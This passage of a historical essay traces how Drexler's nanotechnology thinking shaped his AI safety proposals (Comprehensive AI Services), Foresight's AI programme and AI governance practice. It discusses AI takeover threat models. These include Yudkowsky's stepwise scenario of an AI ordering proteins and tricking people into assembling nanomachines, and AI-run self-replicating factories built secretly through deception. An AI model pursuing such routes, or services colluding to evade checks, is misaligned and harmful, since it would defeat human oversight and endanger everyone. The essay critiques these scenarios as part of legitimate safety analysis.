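Drexler was also working on AI by the time Open Philanthropy asked him about nanotechnology. In 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published his technical report on getting safe, useful work from untrusted AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls that Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee, urged him around 1990 to write up a method of getting trustworthy answers from such systems, which he put off doing for more than 25 years.

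Some of the people who had worked on CRN's projects went to the Singularity Institute. Michael Vassar, who had imagined a secretive nanofactory company for the Task Force, became its president in 2009. Michael Anissimov, a member of CRN's scenario group, was its media director by 2010. Christine Peterson stayed with Foresight, but the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, also has a page for her on its website (MIRI's *Christine Peterson*). Both fields thus drew on the same small circle of people, but this does not show that CRN's ideas shaped MIRI's research. Yudkowsky had begun writing about AI years before CRN existed.

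J. Storrs Hall published *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* in 2007, two years before he became Foresight's president. In it he returned to the question of how to make a machine want to do the right thing, which he had raised at the 2000 gathering. He thought machines might eventually behave more morally than people.

Mark Miller, a computer scientist who attended the 1999 workshop on Foresight's Guidelines, wrote with Drexler in 1988 about computer systems that work like markets, with programs buying and selling resources. Miller then spent much of his career on ways for programs to work together safely even if some are malicious. On a desktop computer, a text editor can usually open any file the user can open, so a malicious editor could copy the user's bank records. In the systems Miller favoured, the editor can open only the document the user picks, so even a malicious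 editor could not reach the bank records. Drexler thanked Miller in his 2019 report, which also relies on limiting what each program can do.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of papers he shared online between December 2016 and November 2018. He was answering Bostrom's account of AI risk in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which somebody builds a general-purpose AI that acts on the world to achieve its own goals. The AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, who can then no longer control it.

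Drexler thought researchers could reach the same level of ability without building such an agent, through an alternative he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a letter or designing an aircraft wing. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI, or artificial general intelligence. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), he explained that he avoided the term "AGI" because people use it to mean an agent.

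He argues that if AI gradually automates every kind of human task, it will also automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing a network, choosing how to train it and testing the result. By 2017, researchers had already used AI to find better network designs and training methods. Better tools speed up the work of making better tools, so progress could become extremely fast without any program rewriting itself.

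Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A perfect translator would need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human psychology. But its task begins when it receives a text and ends when it returns the translation. Training it to work better and more efficiently would push it to use all its computing power on that text, because planning for next year would waste effort. Drexler concluded that broad knowledge does not by itself make a system dangerous.

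He also distinguished learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already knowing what to do. A human brain learns and performs at the same time, but developers can train an AI system, stop its learning and release a fixed version. A company with a million self-driving cars can collect data from all of them, train a new version centrally and test it before any car uses it. Inspectors can then examine a stable version, which they could not do if each car rewrote its own software on the road.

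A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if maximising a single quantity, called utility. Drexler pointed out that we can infer very little about a translation service from this, because it can satisfy the theorem without having preferences about what happens after it finishes. The theorem also does not apply to groups, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, so it does not show that thousands of services would together behave like a single agent.

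Competition between services could be useful. A client might ask one system to design a bridge and reward another for finding faults in the design. The two might collude, so Drexler wanted systems that differed from one another and had no chance to build up a relationship, such as a critic that keeps no memory of earlier jobs and so cannot return favours.

Drexler also considered what developers could do if they had already come close to building a dangerous, self-improving system. They could go back to an earlier saved version and have many variants compete to produce a "learning kernel", the shortest program able to learn a wide range of tasks. Facts about geography or human weaknesses would make the program longer without helping it learn, so the competition would strip them out. People could then train the kernel on material they had chosen. This is an ingenious use of an untrusted system,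 but a harmful goal may take very little space to write down, so even a short program could contain one.

### How much hardware it would take

The danger also depends on who can afford a powerful AI. Drexler estimated this by comparing the same job in a machine and in a brain. For a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second,

R = (share of the brain's activity the job needs) / (share of the machine's capacity it needs)

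where R is the machine's capacity as a multiple of the brain's. A speech-recognition system of the time needed about 10⁹ operations a second, or a millionth of such a machine. If a person uses about a thousandth of the brain's activity for the same job, R is 0.001 / 0.000001, or 1,000. Drexler's figures for image recognition and translation both gave about 100, and an older comparison of robot vision with the human retina gave about 10.

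The brain's share is an educated guess, and nobody can say exactly which part of listening a speech-recognition program reproduces. But the guess would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more in every case to reverse the conclusion. Drexler thought that affordable machines would probably be fast enough to run superintelligent software once somebody had written it. Companies now train their leading models in enormous data centres, but if Drexler was right about running them, a government could not count on a shortage of hardware to stop dangerous people from running a stolen or published model.

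### The parallel with the nanofactory

Drexler had made a very similar argument about nanotechnology in 2004, when he and Phoenix wrote that manufacturing did not need free-moving replicators.

| | Molecular manufacturing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people feared | A replicator that carries everything it needs to copy itself | An agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals |
| Drexler's alternative | Fixed tools in a factory, directed from outside | Separate services, each doing a limited task for a client |
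| Source of rapid growth | Factories make the parts of more factories | Services develop better services |
| Remaining danger | People make weapons, or build a replicator on purpose | People misuse the services, or build a dangerous agent on purpose |

In both cases he kept the rapid growth but spread it over a system that people direct, and he argued that the dangerous machine would be harder to build and would offer its makers nothing extra.

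In the report's introduction and overview, Drexler argues from software engineering and from how companies already develop AI, and does not draw this parallel. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, drew it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), where he offered Drexler's work on nanotechnology as useful context and thought the parallels were clear. Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times and revised his summary after Drexler commented on drafts. Drexler may well have reused his earlier reasoning, but the evidence for that is the similarity and Ngo's reading of it.

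The argument is weaker for AI than for manufacturing. A manufacturer has no use for a machine that leaves the factory on its own, or for the extra equipment that lets a replicator live in the wild. But a general AI system may cost less than a thousand specialised ones, because what it learns from one task helps it with others. A business may also want an agent that can run a long project without asking for instructions.

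### Objections to CAIS

Ngo thought that if Drexler's services were each very powerful, it would be hard to be sure that any one of them was safe, but if they were weak, it would be hard to combine them into something that could compete with a single agent. He also thought many tasks were hard to divide. While writing his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising it. He could not see how separate services for understanding an idea and writing about it would share that work.

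He also expected competition to remove the people in charge. If an AI gives a company better strategic advice than its chief executive can, and other AIs carry the advice out, the owners have little reason to keep the executive. They might then tell the whole system to "maximise shareholder value", a goal with no natural stopping point. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But in the report he argued that leaders would keep strategic decisions for themselves, since speed matters less in strategy than in battle or trading, and a system able to make an excellent decision could just as easily suggest one. That is probably true of presidents and founders, who like power, but it is less likely to be true of a struggling company whose rivals have already handed over control.

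Even if CAIS came first, Ngo thought researchers should concentrate on unified agents, because he considered them much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. This comparison depends on the starting risks, and Drexler would have disputed the higher one, for unified agents, at least in a world that already had powerful services to defend it.

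A single general system has since proved easier to build than Drexler had expected. One language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded in 2023 that this weakened part of his case, though he still saw no good reason to prefer one powerful agent to a group of systems with limited roles. By December 2026 the leading companies were selling general models as agents that work alone for hours, so his claim that general agents "offer no compelling value" has done badly as a forecast of what people would want to build. It has held up better as advice, because developers do divide long projects among several copies of a model, set some copies to check others and release fixed versions that they can test.

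### From active shields to AI security

Drexler proposed using AI services for defence before anyone built a dangerous agent. AI systems would first play attackers and defenders in simulations, where the attackers had every advantage in technique but the defenders could have far greater resources. Governments would then deploy the defences that had won by a wide margin, watch for any build-up of threatening physical equipment, and step in when necessary. He imagined "impartial, genuinely defensive security services" that could keep the peace even if some superintelligent agents did not share human values.

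This closely resembles Drexler's 1986 plan for active shields, with AI doing much of the design. Bill Joy's objection that such shields would be too dangerous to deploy applies here too. Drexler acknowledged that the idea raised constitutional and legal questions he had not explored.

The plan also needs time for defences to be built. Bostrom had written that an AI has a "superpower" only if its ability far exceeds that of everyone else combined. Drexler replied that a new superintelligent agent would have no such advantage in a world already full of capable AI systems. But if one country made a secret advance in computer chips, it could run better systems than anyone else and might attack before the others had finished their defences. That possibility also gives people a strong motive to build a dangerous agent early. Drexler's argument that such an agent would have little commercial value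 does not address this motive.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. In *About the Author*, Drexler describes himself as a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, where he studies the geopolitics of advanced AI, and as an adviser to two AI governance organisations. He publishes his recent essays in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race", from May 2025, argued that AI's military effects are so uncertain that countries would be safer seeking stability through cooperation. "Coercive Cooperation", two weeks later, was about using strategic pressure to overcome the obstacles to a deal that benefits both sides. In June he returned to his older theme, arguing that even a generalist AI becomes one specialist among many.

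These essays depart from Drexler's 1986 plan for the democracies to build assemblers first. His position on AI is now much closer to that of Mark Gubrud, who criticised the plan.

### Nanotechnology as something an AI might build

Most people who worry about AI no longer expect human engineers to build nanofactories soon. They are more likely to mention nanotechnology as something a superintelligence could invent. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this scenario in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book that also contained Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology. He wanted to show how an AI with only an internet connection might quickly gain physical power.

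1. The AI works out how to design proteins that fold into the shapes it wants.
2. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the proteins and post them.
3. It pays or tricks somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker beside the beaker.
5. That machine builds better ones, until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

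Yudkowsky suggested that this might take about a week. Drexler had described essentially the same route in 1986, from designed proteins to tougher machines, but with generations of engineers doing the work instead of an AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a similar danger, in which nanofactories hidden around the world suddenly start producing nerve gas or tiny robots that hunt people.

In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky described "diamondoid bacteria", machines with a diamond-like structure that would build copies of themselves from air and sunlight. They would spread around the world on high-altitude winds, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Freitas's 20-month limit gives little reassurance about this scenario, because he based it on the heat released by converting the whole biosphere. If a milligram of machines could kill one person, an AI would need only about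 eight tonnes to kill everyone.

AI has already made the first step much easier, but the last two would still need reliable reactions that nobody has found. In 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal looked for research on "diamondoid bacteria" and found very little experimental work that could lead to them. An AI might think a thousand times faster than a chemist, but it would still have to wait for reactions to finish and for instruments to measure them. It could replace some experiments with calculation, but calculating exactly how electrons behave takes too much computing power for all but small groups of atoms, and the usual approximations sometimes give wrong answers. A week therefore seems far too short, and months of unusual laboratory work would give people a chance to notice.

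Yudkowsky's answer to such objections was that the scenario showed the least a superintelligence could do. He expected a real one to find something better that people had not thought of. It is reasonable to expect a stronger opponent to surprise a weaker one. But no discovery in chemistry could count against this answer, so anyone who accepts it should give the particular scenario little weight as evidence.

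Another answer is that robotic factories able to build copies of themselves would have much the same effect as Drexler's nanotechnology. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument. The factories would be large and made of ordinary materials, so they would require no new chemistry, and the author thinks they would be enough to replace human civilisation. The essay cites an estimate by Carl Feynman that such factories could double in number about every five weeks. At that rate, one factory would become about 1,400 in a year and nearly two million in two years, if there were enough metal and electricity.

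Part of the argument still holds, because an AI that controlled such factories would no longer need people to run its power stations or make its chips, and human workers could not stop it by refusing to cooperate. But its attack would no longer be sudden and invisible. A government can see a steelworks from a satellite and bomb it, and five weeks is much longer than the half-day in which Phoenix expected a nanofactory to copy itself. The essay's reply is that an AI could build the first factories in secret, or in ordinary plants that people thought they controlled. It would then have to win people's trust first, and the danger would come more from deception than from manufacturing.

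Molecular nanotechnology remains a common example in forecasts. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of taking over research. The newsletter calls for thinking harder about what it would take to build such things. Drexler's supporters had spent thirty years trying to work that out for their own machines, and their experience suggests that a design can be physically possible long before anyone knows how to make the first part.

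Drexler now gives nanotechnology a small role. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, an undated essay on PicoBlog, he tells readers that they can ignore nanotechnology's prospects for most practical purposes. He thinks other advances from AI will change the world enough to justify the same policies. This is sensible, because a government can prepare for AI-designed diseases and fast-changing weapons without deciding whether Drexler or Smalley was right. He has not abandoned the field, however. In October 2024 Foresight held an event with him to launch a free program for designing molecular machines.

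### Foresight's AI programme

Foresight began holding regular meetings on AI strategy in 2017. The first was about how soon AGI might arrive and what governments should do about it, and the 2018 meeting was about cooperation between the great powers. Allison Duettmann, who had studied the philosophy of AI and joined Foresight in 2015, led much of this work and later became president. She helped start the institute's AI safety grants and a prize for computer security, and co-edited *Superintelligence: Coordination & Strategy*, according to an earlier version of her Foresight Institute biography, *Allison Duettmann*.

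Foresight's views are clearest in *Gaming the Future* (2022), by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson. They see civilisation as already superintelligent, because millions of people with different aims and knowledge achieve things that none of them could do alone. They think this works because people mostly cooperate by choice. They want AI systems to join this arrangement without any one system, company or government taking control of it. They look for tools that let strangers deal safely with one another, such as encryption, contracts that computers enforce, and software that limits each program's access, which Miller has worked on. They also revive Drexler's defences in a chapter on "multipolar active shields", which several groups would run so that no single owner could use them to rule the rest.

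The institute's meetings have had the same focus. In May 2024 it held a workshop in San Francisco on cryptography, security and "multipolar scenarios", meaning futures in which many groups have powerful AI. At a 2026 workshop on secure and sovereign AI, Duettmann gave a talk called "Sovereign Compute Starts at Home".

Foresight now concentrates its AI funding on two shared workplaces, or "nodes", in San Francisco and Berlin, which offer grants, office space and computing power. Its call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October 2026 and offered grants that were typically $30,000 to $100,000 but could be larger. Applicants were expected to plan to work at a node in person, and the institute rarely made exceptions for people who wanted only the money.

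| Area | Examples | Typical grant |
|---|---|---|
| Local computing | Machines that people or communities own and control | Towards the upper end |
| Coordination and accountability | Cooperation between people and AI systems, insurance against AI risks, open governance | Lower for human empowerment, insurance and governance |
| Science done mainly by AI | Automated nanotechnology, copying brains in software, biology | Towards the upper end |

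Reviews take about three months, so the institute should choose the winners around the end of January 2027. It will judge proposals partly by how much they could reduce existential risk from AI, and it wants results within one to three years because it thinks AGI may come soon. A project on automated nanotechnology seems unlikely to do well on the first criterion, since faster nanotechnology was one of the dangers Drexler expected from AI. Foresight is promoting a technology while guarding against its dangers, as it did in the 1990s, but it now pays directly for some safety work.

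Its case for decentralisation is that a few companies are gathering the computers, the talent and the power to decide how people use AI. People with local hardware can keep working if a large company raises its prices or a government cuts off access. Outside researchers can also check the big companies' claims. If a single system goes wrong, or a would-be dictator takes control of it, other people still have the means to resist.

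Foresight's decentralised hardware carries the same risk that led Phoenix and Treder to want a central controller for every nanofactory. A computer that nobody else can switch off is as dangerous as an unrestricted nanofactory if it can run an AI able to design a disease. Decentralisation is safest when defence is easier than attack. Better computer security and shared defences could make defence easier, but Foresight is spreading the hardware before anyone knows whether they will.

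Foresight's leadership changed just as the call was closing. Allison Duettmann was president and chief executive until October 2026 and now sits on the board, according to the current version of her staff biography (Foresight Institute, *Allison Duettmann*). Foresight Institute lists Peterson as interim president. The directors also include James Bennett, who was on the original board of three, and Dean Tribble, Miller's business partner.

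### Which methods AI governance inherited

Many practices in AI governance resemble earlier ones in nanotechnology, but that does not always mean they were borrowed from it. Safety guidelines are an example. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar and published a set of AI principles. Foresight had also looked to Asilomar when it drafted its rules in 1999, but both groups were following the biologists who had met there in 1975. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published its first safety policy, with safety levels based on those that biologists use for laboratories. Biology's influence on all three sets of guidelines is better documented than nanotechnology's influence on the two for AI.

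Drexler provides a more direct connection. His *Reframing Superintelligence* recommended interim AI safety guidelines that would begin by writing down what good developers already did. Developers can follow such guidelines immediately and with little effort, unlike Foresight's rules for replicators. This would be a good lesson to draw from nanotechnology, though Drexler did not present it as one.

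The scenarios are more likely to share only a resemblance. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading American developer slows down and people keep control. Like CRN's scenarios, *AI 2027* uses secret projects, espionage and nervous presidents to show how sensible decisions might lead to disaster.

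However, *AI 2027* credits trend forecasts, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, not CRN. Armies and oil companies had used scenarios for decades before either group did. CRN told its writers to assume nanofactories by 2022, whereas Kokotajlo's group tried to estimate from measured progress when AI would reach each stage. That makes *AI 2027* easier to prove wrong, and more useful, because readers can compare it with events month by month.

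The idea of building defences first is the easiest to trace. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his list of sudden disasters that could end humanity. He proposed "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, one of his examples, he wanted defences in place before many countries had the means to attack. His proposal was a more general form of Drexler's argument for active shields. Bostrom used the idea again in *Superintelligence*, and Drexler cited that book for it in 2019 when he proposed his AI security services.

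Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for something similar in a 2023 essay. He named his approach "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. "Differential" points to Bostrom's idea, but much of the essay is about vaccines, clean air and computer security, which people had good reasons to want regardless of nanotechnology.

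Other researchers drew lessons from the nanotechnology that governments had funded. Andrew Maynard had been chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which studied the safety of nanoscale products. In 2023 he and Sean Dudley published a commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology* on what AI developers could learn from that field. In a summary for The Conversation, they recommended that developers consult widely, early and often, including with people who know little about the technical details. Such people may know how a hospital or school works, or which harms the public will not accept.

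This is good advice for AI that millions of people already use. The field it comes from had products, budgets and regulators, which Foresight and CRN lacked. But wide consultation did not lead to serious work on nanotechnology's most extreme risks. The National Research Council's committee was also broad, and it set those risks aside. An AI policy modelled on that experience could deal well with biased hiring software but fail to address the loss of human control.
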